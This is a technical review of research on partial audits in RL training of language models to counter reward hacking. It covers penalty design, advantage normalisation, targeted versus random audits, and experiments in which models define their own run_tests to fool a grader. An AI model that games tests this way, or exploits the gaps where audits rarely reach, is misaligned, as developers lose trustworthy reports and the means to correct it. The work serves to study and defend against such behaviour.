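Suppose the system audits an exploit with probability p and replaces its reward a with c. The expected reward is a + p(c − a), so the audit affects it only through the product p(c − a). The group's average is a sum of rewards divided by K, so the audit affects its expectation, and the expected difference between an answer's reward and the average, only through these products. The directions that make up the update do not depend on the audit, so the same is true of the expected update. Auditing every exploit and changing its reward by −2 therefore has the same average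 effect as auditing 28% of them and changing their rewards by −7.14. The average effect is also the same whether the system selects answers to audit one at a time or in whole groups.

The lemma describes the raw gradient, before the optimiser processes it. Li and colleagues used an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradients. They also clipped gradients, shrinking any above a fixed size. Both steps are nonlinear, so two audit schemes with the same average gradient can change the parameters differently. For example, if audits happen to catch many exploits in one batch, the gradient may be so large that clipping removes part of the penalty.

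### Cancelling the push and reversing it

An obvious choice for the reward of a caught exploit is the failure reward b, since the careful evaluation has shown that the answer failed. If the audit covers a whole group in which every pass is an exploit, all the answers then have reward b and every advantage is 0, by Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues. The group no longer reinforces exploits, but it doesn't make them less likely either. Exploits in unaudited groups still receive positive advantages, so the total update still favours exploits.

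The reflected penalty, 2b − a, reverses the push. In the example, the four exploits earn −0.8 and the four failures 0.2. The average is −0.3, so each exploit is 0.5 below it. The advantages are −0.94 for exploits and +0.94 for failures, the negatives of their values without an audit. The reflected penalty is the only fixed reward for caught exploits that produces an equal and opposite push both with and without the division by σ.

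The general rule depends on λ = (b − c)/(a − b), the distance of c below the failure reward in units of the gap between a pass and a failure. With centred advantages, auditing the group multiplies every advantage by −λ, so a heavier penalty pushes harder. With normalised advantages, the spread of the rewards grows in the same proportion as the penalty and cancels it. A caught exploit that earns −0.8, −5.94 or −100 has an advantage of −0.94 in every case. (A small constant that training code adds to σ changes this slightly.)

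Normalisation also cancels a partial discount. If a caught exploit earns 0.7, halfway between a failure and a pass, its centred advantage falls from +0.5 to +0.25. Its normalised advantage stays at +0.94, so the discount doesn't change the update.

The effect is different when a group also contains honest passes. Suppose the eight answers are four exploits, two honest passes and two failures. If every caught exploit earns the failure reward, the group's average is 0.45, so each exploit has a centred advantage of −0.25 and each honest pass +0.75. Each exploit had +0.25 before the audit, so the failure reward alone reverses its advantage. Li and colleagues give a general formula for the penalised reward, 2μ − a, where a is the exploit's reward before the audit and μ is the average reward of the answers that are not exploits. It reverses every exploit's advantage and leaves the differences among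 the other answers unchanged, but computing it requires auditing every pass in the group. In this group μ is 0.7 and the formula gives 0.2, which equals the failure reward.

The failure reward is thus enough where the model often solves the task, but weakest where it rarely does. In groups with few successes, the reflected penalty reinforces the model's existing ways of failing. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so pushing four exploits down by 0.94 pushes four failures up by 0.94.

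### Why a larger penalty stops helping

The previous examples assumed an audit of every pass in the group. Random audits of single answers often catch one exploit and leave others in the same group unexamined. Dividing by σ then severely weakens large penalties.

If one answer in a group of eight receives an enormous penalty, its reward lies some large distance D below the group's average, and the other seven lie about D/7 above it, since the differences among them are negligible by comparison. The standard deviation of the group is then D√8/7, so the penalised answer's advantage is −D divided by D√8/7, or −2.47, however large the penalty. Lemma 2 of Li and colleagues shows that in a group of K answers, no normalised advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for groups of eight and −3.75 for the groups of 16 in the LeetCode environment.

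Under their Proposition 3, every other answer's advantage approaches +1/√K as the penalty grows, or +0.35 in a group of eight, whether that answer is an honest pass, a failure or an exploit that escaped the audit. In a group of eight passes, all advantages are 0 before any audit. If an audit condemns one of them and the penalty is very large, the advantage of each uncaught exploit in the group rises to +0.35.

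A large penalty on one answer also weakens what the policy learns from the honest answers in its group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which studies outliers in rewards, proves that one extreme reward makes the differences between all the other answers' advantages vanish. Normally an honest pass gets a higher advantage than a failure, and that difference teaches the model the task. With one sufficiently large penalty in the group, both get the same advantage.

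Li and colleagues work through an example with four exploits and four failures, using the same budget as in Countdown-Code. The system audits each pass independently with probability 28%, and inverse-propensity weighting sets the reward for a caught exploit at −5.94. An exploit then earns −0.8 on average, one point less than an honest failure, so it is clearly unprofitable by the break-even calculation.

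Li and colleagues measure the effect on the policy by adding the advantages of the exploits in a group and dividing by K. The result, the push on exploits, is positive if the group's update reinforces them. If the audit catches one exploit, that exploit has an advantage of −2.42, but the other three have +0.59 each and the failures +0.17, so the push is only −0.08. The table lists every possible outcome and the push under centred advantages.

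| Exploits caught (of 4) | Probability | Push, normalised | Push, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.468 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.21 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.33 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.54 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.25 |

With centred advantages, the average push is −0.25, the same as if the system audited every pass. With normalised advantages, it is +0.016, compared with −0.468 if the system audits every pass and +0.468 if it audits none. In the normalised case, random audits therefore remove nearly all of the push toward exploits but do not reverse it.

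Raising the penalty further achieves little. Even an unlimited penalty lowers the average push in this group only to about −0.04, because the limit caps the push from each caught exploit. At audit rates below about 25%, no penalty makes the average push negative, although the break-even calculation for a 25% audit rate requires only that a caught exploit score below −2.8.

Proposition 7 of Li and colleagues extends this to low audit rates in general. If the audits catch no exploit in a group, the advantages there are the same as without audits. With four exploits and a 5% audit rate, that happens 81% of the time. The limit also bounds the effect of any catch, so at this audit rate the push in the example group cannot fall below +0.29, whatever the penalty. As the audit rate approaches zero, the push approaches its unaudited value. A larger penalty therefore cannot make up for auditing very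 few episodes, at least when training uses normalised advantages.

Auditing whole groups at random does not solve the problem. If the system audits the example group with probability 28% and gives caught exploits the reflected penalty, the push is −0.468 in 28% of cases and +0.468 in the rest, an average of +0.206. A heavier penalty does not help, because the push in an audited group of exploits and failures does not depend on the penalty's size. The average push becomes negative only if the system audits more than half of such groups.

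*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) explains this pattern in another setting, a choice between an action that always earns 0.9 and one that earns 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. The second action is worse on average, so training should make it less common. But if all the attempts in a group share a single random outcome, dividing by σ leaves only the sign of each win or loss, not its size. The risky action wins four times out of five, so the expected update favours it. In groups of eight, the normalised update still favours the risky action even when each attempt has a separate outcome. With centred advantages that are not divided by σ, the expected update favours the safe action in both cases.

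When audits are rare and penalties are heavy, an exploit has the same kind of payoff as Gupta's risky action, with frequent small gains and an occasional large loss. The break-even calculation accounts for the size of each loss, but a normalised update depends mostly on how often the exploit produces a gain.

Heavy penalties can still help under normalisation when the audit rate is high enough, but the effect then depends on how the system distributes the audits. Li and colleagues calculate the push in a group of 16 with eight exploits, two honest passes and six failures, at an audit rate of 40% and with the LeetCode rewards. If a caught exploit earns −11.5, the push is −0.149 when single answers are audited and +0.033 when whole groups are audited. With single-answer audits, almost every group contains at least one large penalty, which also shrinks the advantages of the uncaught exploits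 in that group. If a caught exploit earns 0, the push is positive under both schemes, and slightly lower for whole groups (+0.116) than for single answers (+0.132).

### Inverse-propensity weighting and its noise

Inverse-propensity weighting can be applied to rewards or to advantages. The example applied it to rewards. By Lemma 1, this gives the same expected gradient as a full audit when advantages are centred. The result doesn't hold when advantages are normalised, because the enlarged penalty changes the σ by which the group's advantages are divided.

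Even with centred advantages, a single update can be far from the average. In the example, the push on exploits averages −0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The audits catch nothing in 27% of such groups, and the update then reinforces all four exploits. Auditing whole groups instead of single answers doubles the standard deviation to 0.80 in this group, because the audits then catch either all four exploits or none.

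Auditing single answers has a different source of noise, which the total push does not show. The exploits in a group can be different programs, each with its own direction in parameter space, so it matters which of them receives the penalty. For a rule that audits only part of each group, Li and colleagues shuffled the advantages among the exploits in each group and measured how much the update changed along the direction that makes exploits more likely. The typical change was 0.85 to 2.2 times the rule's average effect along that direction, depending on how they sampled the answers. When an audit covers the whole group, all the exploits in it have the same advantage, so shuffling changes nothing.

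The second version has three steps and applies the correction after normalisation. Li and colleagues credit it to Sakib and colleagues, who proposed it for training coding agents.

1. The training code computes each group's normalised advantages from the cheap grader's rewards.
2. With probability q, the system audits every pass in the group and recomputes the advantages with the corrected rewards.
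3. The training code divides the difference between the two sets of advantages by q and adds it to the first set.

Proposition 8 of Li and colleagues shows that the corrected advantages equal those of a full audit on average, with or without the division by σ. In the example group, a full audit changes an exploit's advantage from +0.94 to −0.94, a difference of −1.87. At q = 28%, the correction enlarges this difference to −6.68, so each exploit has an advantage of −5.75 in an audited group and +0.94 in an unaudited one. The average is −0.94, the same as under a full audit. The limit of −2.47 does not apply, because the correction comes after the division. The training code must not normalise again afterwards, since that would bring the limit back.

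The correction adds noise. The variance of a corrected advantage is (1 − q)/q times the square of the difference that the audit makes. In the example, the corrected advantage has a standard deviation of 3.0, more than three times its average size. At a 5% audit rate, the standard deviation would be 8.2.

Combining many groups in a batch reduces the noise. Suppose a batch has 32 groups like the one in the example. The combined update pushes against exploits whenever the share of groups audited exceeds half of q. At q = 28%, this requires at least five audited groups, and about 3% of updates fall short. At q = 5%, one audited group is enough, but 19% of batches contain none, and in those every exploit is reinforced in full. Real batches contain fewer groups with exploits, and their exploits differ, so the noise would be larger.

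Both versions of the weighting are meant to produce the update a full audit would. A developer can instead accept some bias in exchange for less noise, as Li and colleagues do by auditing low-pass groups first and not enlarging the penalty. The unaudited groups then still push the policy toward exploits, so the method works only if the audited groups push it away more strongly.

The push on exploits is only a rough guide to what an update does, because it adds up advantages and ignores the directions in which the answers move the parameters. Li and colleagues found that their partial-audit rule lowered the push by 0.043 compared with auditing low-pass groups first, but they detected no difference in the update's effect on the probability of exploits.

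### A correction aimed at exploits alone

In the LeetCode environment, Li and colleagues estimated the direction that makes exploits more likely and the direction that makes correct answers more likely. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Pushing directly against exploits would therefore also make correct answers less likely, because both involve writing code that passes.

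Moya and colleagues designed their projected audit correction to avoid this side effect. It leaves the regular grader's rewards unchanged and adds a separate term to the update. To compute this term, the training code finds the direction that most quickly lowers the total probability of the exploits identified by the audits, then removes any part that would change the overall pass rate. The remaining term can only shift probability between exploits and correct answers, so correct answers gain whatever probability exploits lose. This assumes that the regular grader accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some, the total share of correct answers could still fall.

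In the simple model with one task and three possible answers, the correct answer has probability 0.2, the exploit 0.3 and the failure 0.5. Without a correction, training raises the exploit's probability at a rate of 0.063 and the correct answer's at 0.032. A direct push of strength 1 against the exploit lowers the exploit's rate by 0.070 but raises the correct answer's by only 0.007. The rest of the probability taken from the exploit goes to failures. The projected correction of the same strength lowers the exploit's rate by 0.028 and raises the correct answer's by the same amount.

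The projected correction is gentler, so it needs more strength to overcome the cheap grader's pressure toward exploits. At strength 1, the exploit's probability still rises at a rate of 0.035, but the correct answer's rises faster, at 0.060. The share of passes that are exploits therefore falls even though exploits become more common. That share falls at any strength above 0.21, but the exploit becomes less likely only above 2.2. At strength 3, the exploit's probability falls at a rate of 0.022 and the correct answer's rises at 0.117.

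Theorem 5.1 of Moya and colleagues states both conditions in general. If the correction outweighs the pressure toward exploits, the exploit share falls and correct answers become more common. If it also outweighs the rate at which ordinary training raises the probability of exploits, exploits themselves become rarer. With the further assumption that the correction keeps a minimum strength throughout training, the exploit share q at time t obeys

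q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where λ is the strength the developer chooses, κ measures how effectively the correction reduces exploits, and D is the largest pressure toward them. The initial share decays exponentially, and what remains depends on how the pressure compares with the correction. If D is 0.2 and λκ is 0.5, a share that starts at 60% falls toward a ceiling of 10%.

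The theorem assumes complete audit coverage, meaning that the probability of any exploit outside the audited set stays at zero throughout training. That is a very strong requirement for a method meant to reduce the number of audits. Partial coverage can be enough if the correction carries over to unaudited exploits. This is plausible when they resemble the audited ones, as when many programs define an empty `run_tests`, but audits of one trick give little information about the direction of an unrelated one.

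Random audits with inverse-propensity weights can supply the full direction on average, though with more noise when audits are rare. The correction has no fixed ceiling, unlike a heavy penalty in a normalised group, because it bypasses the group's rewards.

If the model never solves a task honestly, every pass is an exploit. Lowering the probability of exploits is then the same as lowering the pass rate, so the projection removes the whole correction. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that correct answers always have nonzero probability. The reflected penalty still pushes against exploits when there are no honest solutions, as long as some answers in the group fail.

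The theorem also describes training in continuous time with exact gradients. In practice, the projection uses an estimated reward gradient, and Adam then rescales each parameter separately, so a correction that in theory does not change the pass rate may change it in the actual update. Moya and colleagues therefore recommend checking that each update opposes exploits while approximately preserving progress in the pass rate.

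## Do partial audits stop exploitation in experiments?

Partial audits have nearly eliminated exploits in small models, but the simplest kind, random audits with a moderate penalty, failed. Li and colleagues ran the most extensive tests, in the LeetCode and Countdown-Code environments. They trained a model without audits until it exploited the grader in about a quarter of its episodes, then continued training from that point for 40 steps under various audit rules.

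The LeetCode runs used the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. In Countdown-Code, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B wrote eight answers to each of 32 puzzles per step. The runs in a comparison started from the same parameters and received the same tasks at every step, so any difference between them came from the audit rule or chance. Li and colleagues ran the careful check on every answer to measure the results, but the optimiser used only the verdicts within the audit budget. The exploit rates below are averages over the last ten steps unless stated otherwise. The main comparisons have three runs each with different random seeds, and many others have only one.

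### Random audits of a third of passes

In LeetCode, random audits of a third of passes barely slowed exploitation. A caught exploit received the reflected penalty, which lowered its reward from 3.5 to −2.5. With audits of randomly chosen single answers, exploits made up 46% to 56% of episodes by the end, compared with 53% without audits. With audits of every pass in randomly chosen groups, they made up 36% to 52%. One Countdown-Code run with random whole-group audits ended at 50%.

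The break-even calculation predicts this failure. At this audit rate, exploiting earns more expected reward than honest work on any problem that the model solves less than 34% of the time. The calculation also suggests, wrongly, that the model should work honestly on easier problems. Li and colleagues took the models trained with random group audits and tested them on LeetCode problems not used in training. On the hardest third, 94% of answers defined their own run_tests function, which replaces the real tests, and on the easiest third 98.6% did. But 31.8% of answers to the hardest problems counted as exploits, compared with 1.9% of answers to the easiest, because on easy problems the solution next to the function was usually right.

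The 34% threshold assumes that a model must choose between honest work and exploiting, but in LeetCode it can do both. An audit runs the real tests, so an answer that solves the problem keeps its reward of 3.5 even if it also defines run_tests. If the solution is wrong, defining the function raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1.52. Adding it to every honest attempt therefore raises the average reward unless every attempt is correct. To remove that incentive with random audits, the developer would have to meet the stricter condition that exploiting earns less than an honest failure.

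Li and colleagues also tried random audits that easily met the stricter condition. They audited 40% of passes and gave each caught exploit −11.5, so exploits earned −2.5 on average, three points less than honest failures. Whole-group audits did not suppress exploits in either of two runs. Audits of single answers ended with exploit rates 39 and 32 percentage points lower than whole-group audits, but they suppressed exploits in only one of the two runs. In the other, the rate climbed back to 13.7%. These runs used normalised advantages, which depend very little on the size of the penalty. A penalty beyond break-even is therefore not enough to stop exploitation under this form of training.

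### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

The rule that worked best for Li and colleagues keeps the reflected penalty but changes which answers the system audits. It sorts the groups in a batch by their number of passes and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. If four groups have 2, 4, 6 and 12 passes and the budget is eight audits, a third of all passes, the system audits the first two groups in full, which uses six audits. The third group needs six more but only two remain, so the system audits it with probability one third. The expected number of audits is therefore eight, and the group with 12 passes receives none.

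Low-pass groups have priority for audits because an uncaught exploit gets the largest advantage there. With normalised advantages, an exploit in a group of 16 answers has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if eight answers pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. In a group whose passes are all exploits, an audit with the reflected penalty reverses these advantages. Auditing a lone exploit therefore changes the update as much as about four audits in a group with eight passes, or fifteen in a group with fifteen. Low-pass groups also tend to come from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be an exploit.

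Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues formalizes the argument for rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and give every caught exploit the same reward. Among these rules, auditing low-pass groups first produces the lowest expected push toward exploits for a given number of audits, provided that the value of each audit does not rise with the number of passes in the group. The proof treats the audit budget as a knapsack and fills it first with the groups that give the most value per audit. The condition may not hold exactly in real data, so Li and colleagues scored the rule on large fixed samples of answers under various audit rates and penalties. It was the best of its class in 123 of 144 cases and very close to the best in the rest.

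In LeetCode, the rule removed nearly all exploits within about ten steps in all three runs, and at most 0.16% of episodes were exploits at the end. On problems outside the training set, the exploit rate was 0.1% to 0.3%, compared with 49% to 62% after random group audits and 14.9% before the 40 steps began. The share of answers that defined run_tests also fell below 0.4% in the last ten steps, even though the penalty never applied to those that also solved the problem.

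The targeted rule used 53% as many audits as random group auditing. Its budget was the same, a third of passes, but passes became rarer as exploits disappeared. Its audits were also more likely to catch an exploit. In the first five steps, when the models were still similar, 55% to 63% of them did, compared with 44% to 46% of random group audits.

These rates imply that the targeted rule caught roughly 43% of exploits at that stage, compared with 33% for random audits. An exploit then earned about 0.95 on average, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, yet training eliminated exploits. The break-even penalty is therefore not strictly necessary under normalised advantages either, because catching an exploit with a large advantage counts for more than catching one with a small advantage, a difference that the average reward does not reflect.

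Suppressing exploits did not detectably raise the LeetCode model's rate of correct answers, in training or on new problems, compared with random group audits. Most of the answers that would have been exploits became honest failures. In Countdown-Code, the model trained with the targeted rule solved 5.3 percentage points more of the test puzzles than the one trained with random group audits, but this result comes from a single pair of runs.

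Theorem 1 covers one update from a fixed policy, so it does not guarantee success over a whole run. Li and colleagues tested how well a single update predicts the outcome by calculating the push at the start of each run and using its sign to predict whether exploits would fall below 2% or stay above 10%. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded it in advance. Most of these runs used closely related designs, and Li and colleagues did not compare the method with a simpler prediction method.

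The size of the push toward exploitation is a poor guide to the final exploit rate. The partial-audit rule of Li and colleagues reduced the push more than the targeted rule did. But in a LeetCode run that started at step 120 instead of step 80, with a 20% budget, the exploit rate ended at 47.8% under the partial-audit rule, compared with 31.3% under the targeted rule. Li and colleagues could not identify the cause.

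### The penalty and the budget

Auditing the groups with the lowest pass rates works only if a caught exploit scores below an honest failure. When Li and colleagues audited the eight lowest-pass groups at each step and gave caught exploits the failure reward, 46% of episodes were exploits at the end, no better than the 42% from auditing eight random groups. The failure reward cancelled the reinforcement of exploits in the audited groups, but this could not outweigh their reinforcement in the unaudited groups. With the reflected penalty, which scores caught exploits below honest failures, auditing the eight lowest-pass groups cut exploits to 0.04%.

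Even auditing every pass did not reliably stop exploitation when a caught exploit earned the failure reward. Three such runs ended with exploit rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%, and up to 43% of answers still defined run_tests. With the reflected penalty and every pass audited, exploits disappeared in all three runs. A much lighter penalty also worked in one run with the targeted rule, where a caught exploit earned −0.25 and a failure earned 0.5. This fits the theory for normalised advantages.

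The audit budget also has to be large enough. With the targeted rule and the reflected penalty, auditing 20% of passes suppressed exploits in both runs, using about three fifths as many audits as the 33% rate. Auditing 10% failed in both runs. At that rate, the unaudited groups push the policy toward exploits more strongly than the audited groups push it away.

A heavier penalty at the 10% budget reduced exploitation only temporarily. With a penalty of −11.5 for each caught exploit, the exploit rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% in steps 36 to 40. Li and colleagues continued the run with the optimiser's stored state reset, and the exploit rate reached 44.9% within ten steps. Normalisation may explain why the heavier penalty did so little, since the increase can make a difference only in groups that also contain honest passes.

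Enlarging the correction after normalisation did work at a 10% audit budget. Li and colleagues multiplied the change that each audit made to a group's advantages by 3.1, and exploits fell to 0.04% with a third of the audits used at the 33% budget. They took the factor of 3.1 from a fixed sample of answers that they had checked in full, and a developer would need such a sample too.

The table lists the LeetCode results for the targeted rule.

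| Share of passes audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in the last ten steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −2.5 | 0% to 0.16% | 3 |
| 20% | −2.5 | 0.12% and 0.27% | 2 |
| 10% | −2.5 | 40.2% and 45.0% | 2 |
| 10% | −11.5 | 7.9%, and rising | 1 |
| 10%, correction enlarged 3.1 times | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1 |

### Random designs that worked

Random audits also suppressed exploits when Li and colleagues enlarged the corrections to make up for the answers they did not audit. In Countdown-Code, they audited single passes at random with probability 28% and used inverse-propensity weighting to set the penalty for each caught exploit at −5.94. When they trained with centred advantages, exploits ended below 1% in all three runs. When they normalised the advantages instead, exploits ended at 19.1% with the same penalties.

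One variant, also trained with centred advantages, used the break-even reward of −2.37 for a caught exploit. Its exploit rate fell from about 25% to 14.7%. To end exploitation, a developer who relies on average reward would need to set the reward for a caught exploit well below break-even, as the −5.94 runs did.

The second random design, the group-level correction, applies inverse-propensity weighting to the advantages of whole groups instead of to rewards. In Countdown-Code, it reduced the exploit rate to between 0.35% and 2.2%. In LeetCode, at a 33% audit rate, it suppressed exploits in two of three runs and left an exploit rate of 3.4% in the third. It also worked in the one LeetCode run at a 10% audit rate, ending with an exploit rate of 0.8%.

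Both designs lowered accuracy in Countdown-Code. On 1,000 test puzzles, models trained with inverse-propensity weighting scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than models trained with the targeted rule. In the second of the three pairs of runs, for example, the scores were about 41% and 52%. The group-level correction lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 11.5 points. It did not detectably lower accuracy in LeetCode, but accuracy there hardly changed even when exploits were widespread, so this is weak evidence that the correction preserves accuracy.

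Part of the gap comes from answers cut off at the length limit. Inverse-propensity weighting left 3% to 14% of answers unfinished, compared with under 2% for the targeted rule. But when Li and colleagues let the model finish 1,779 of the unfinished answers, only nine became correct, so a higher limit would not have closed the gap.

The loss appears to come from noise in the updates. Both random designs are meant to reproduce the update of a full audit, so Li and colleagues also ran a full audit with the reflected penalty. Test accuracy stayed within about two points of the targeted rule's in all three runs, so the full-audit update is not the cause. When they kept the group-level correction but audited low-pass groups more often than the others, test accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of the targeted rule's. That was a single run, and they have not worked out which part of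 the randomness causes the loss.

The table shows the first Countdown-Code run for each design. Honest passes are the share of episodes in the last ten steps that the model solved as intended.

| Design | Exploits | Honest passes | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first, reflected penalty | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Random groups, reflected penalty | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, −5.94 | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
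| The same with normalised advantages | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting at break-even, −2.37 | 14.7% | 36.6% | 1,660 |
| Group-level correction, equal audit probabilities | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Group-level correction, low-pass groups audited more often | 0.3% | 44.7% | 1,498 |
| Every pass audited, reflected penalty | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Li and colleagues also ran the targeted rule in Countdown-Code with advantages that were centred but not normalised, and honest passes rose by a further 4.5 to 11 points across three runs. The answers also grew longer, and in one run nearly a fifth of test answers contained no usable result, mostly because they hit the length limit.

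### Auditing a quarter of passes with a projected correction

Moya and colleagues obtained their strongest result from random audits of single answers with the projected correction, which shifts probability from exploits to correct answers without changing the grader's rewards. They used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on the digit-replacement task, in which copying a hint satisfies the grader. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the grader rejects.

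After training without audits, only 2.2% of answers to test prompts were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. When each accepted answer was instead audited with a probability of one quarter, the share was 95.2%, only two percentage points lower.

The task favours partial audits. Every exploit uses the same trick, copying the hint, so a correction computed from one caught exploit should also discourage unaudited ones. The model had also practised correct answers beforehand, so the correction could shift probability toward them.

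Moya and colleagues also tested the correction in contextual bandits, simple problems in which the learner makes one choice per prompt and receives a reward immediately. With a small neural network, the projected correction made exploits rarer and correct answers more common. Pushing directly against the audited exploits at first reduced both exploits and correct answers. Exploits became more common under gradient regularisation, which uses no audits.

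The projected correction failed when Li and colleagues tested it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy within one step. They then adapted it to their optimiser, Adam, and audited 28% of passes at random, but exploits rose to 64.8% and only 18.1% of answers were correct. Without the projection, the correction left exploits at 15.2%.

Li and colleagues point out that the grader's reward still reinforces exploits under this method, and the correction may have been too weak to outweigh that. They chose the correction's strength at a different starting point, and the adapted version no longer has the guarantees that Moya and colleagues proved, so this one run doesn't refute the method. However, it does make the 95.2% a weak basis for predicting results elsewhere.

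### Random or targeted audits

According to Li and colleagues, the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, October 2026) analyses recorded attempts by coding agents and trains no model. It measures how much noise different random audits add to estimates of the training signal from a full test suite. To reduce that noise, it recommends favouring groups with more passes, the opposite of the order that Li and colleagues use.

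The recommendations differ because the methods have different goals. The method of Sakib and colleagues enlarges the corrections from audited groups to make up for skipped groups on average, so skipping a group adds noise but no bias. Skipping a group with many passes adds more noise, probably because more of its passes could be wrong. The targeted rule of Li and colleagues does not enlarge the corrections, so a skipped group still reinforces its exploits. Each missed audit then does the most damage where few answers pass.

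Even when the aim is to reduce noise, groups with more passes are not always better to audit. In Countdown-Code, the audit probabilities that Li and colleagues chose to reduce noise fell as the number of passes rose. This is because, with normalised advantages, the reflected penalty has the same total effect on a group whose passes are all exploits whether it has one pass or fifteen, measured by the sum of squared changes to the advantages. Auditing fifteen passes, however, takes fifteen times the resources. The best auditing order therefore depends on how exploits are spread over the groups and on the resources each audit takes.

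The evidence favours targeted audits over random ones on efficiency. Targeting halved the number of audits in LeetCode and avoided the accuracy loss of the random designs in Countdown-Code. Better targeting could reduce the number of audits further. Li and colleagues tested a rule that had advance information about which audits would change a group's update most, which no developer would have. It matched the results of the ordinary targeted rule with 648 audits instead of 1,403.

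The weakness of targeting is that, when the budget is small, groups in which most answers pass receive no audits. An exploit that nearly always succeeds is therefore the least likely to be audited. If 14 of 16 answers to a problem are exploits, each still has an advantage of +0.37, so training makes it more likely. If all 16 are exploits, training does not discourage exploitation.

Exploits did move into high-pass groups in one set of LeetCode runs, where a caught exploit earned only the failure reward. At the start, about half of the exploits were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16. As exploitation spread, that share rose to over 80%, because groups fill up with passes as exploits become common, and the lowest-pass groups held no more exploits than random ones. With the reflected penalty, exploits collapsed within ten steps, before they could spread. Targeting therefore has to work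 early, which is consistent with the run that began at step 120 and still ended with 31.3% exploits.

Random audits also estimate how common exploits are. If a developer audits 200 passes at random and finds ten exploits, about 5% of all passes are exploits that the auditor can recognise. Finding ten exploits in 200 audits of groups with low pass rates reveals little about the remaining passes. Random audits can also show that exploits have moved, whereas a targeted rule may appear to succeed because it no longer selects the passes that contain them.

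A developer can combine the two by auditing groups with few passes more often and giving every other group a fixed minimum chance of an audit. The Countdown-Code run that recovered most of the lost accuracy did this, with a minimum of 10% per group. Its weights came from a sample of 1,000 groups in which Li and colleagues had checked all 5,250 passes, over three times as many as they audited in the run itself. A simpler rule, such as halving the audit probability whenever the number of passes doubles, might avoid the need for such a sample, but nobody has tested it.

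Reusing what an audit finds can also make a limited audit budget go further. *TestJack* (2026) does this for coding benchmarks, where each audit is a long session in which an AI agent builds the software and runs tests. When a random audit finds a test that breaks one attempt, the system runs that test on every other attempt at the same task. Replaying a test takes far less work than devising one, so the number of full audits needed is closer to the number of distinct defects than to the number of faulty attempts. The method is also attractive for training when there are groups of answers to the same task. However, an answer's chance of correction would then depend on whether other answers to the task share its flaw, and inverse-propensity weighting requires that chance to be known.

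### Small models and inexpensive audits

All of these experiments used small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. One trick dominated in each language model task, so catching one exploit helped against nearly all the others. If a larger model used many unrelated tricks, partial audits would have to catch each trick separately.

Li and colleagues' runs were also short. At the 10% budget with the heavy penalty, exploitation seemed to have stopped after 20 steps but was common again soon after step 40. Exploitation might also return later in a run that ends at step 40 with almost no exploits, but they did not test longer training. They started every run when exploits were already common, so the results do not cover a model that rarely finds them.

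The audits were also accurate and took few resources to run, so the experiments measure how few audits a method needs but don't show that it works where audits are scarce. Real audits can also be unreliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that language models wrote to close gaps in coding tasks, and 61.9% failed on the reference solution. An auditor that relied on such tests without checking them first would penalise correct code.

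## What happens when exploits or honest solutions are rarely found during training?

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the behaviour that a model produces during training. Even an enormous penalty for defining an empty run_tests has no effect until the model writes such an answer and an audit examines it. Likewise, a reward for solving a problem has no effect until the model solves it. Audits therefore have little influence on exploits the model has barely discovered, and they offer little guidance on tasks it cannot do honestly.

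### Waiting for the first caught exploit

In Wong and colleagues' original LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B exploited the grader, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers before training, but did so routinely after 80 to 100 steps. Each step had 256 episodes, so at the starting rate an exploit appears about once every four steps. If the system audits 5% of passes and every audit is accurate, it catches one exploit in 20, so the first catch comes after about 87 steps on average. By then the model in the unaudited runs had already adopted the exploit.

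If a perfect auditor checks 5% of passes, an average of 19 exploits earn the full reward before an audit catches one. The average is (1 − pd)/(pd), where p is the audit rate and d is the detection rate. It rises to 24 if the auditor recognises only 80% of exploits, and falls to 2 if a perfect auditor checks a third of passes. The model's exploit rate affects only how long the developer waits for an audit to catch an exploit. That wait could be longer than 87 steps, because the 0.09% exploit rate includes failed attempts, which earn no pass reward and are never audited.

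However, the exploit rate does not stay at 0.09%. In the run from which Li and colleagues started their LeetCode experiments, exploits had reached 24.2% of episodes by step 80. If the rate had risen from 0.09% to that level by a constant percentage each step, it would have grown by about 7% per step and doubled every ten steps. The table shows what auditing 5% of episodes would have caught at that growth rate, assuming that the audits did not slow the growth.

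| Step | Exploits as a share of episodes | Exploits so far | Caught so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.6% | 20 | 1 |
| 50 | 3% | 105 | 5 |
| 80 | 24% | 880 | 44 |

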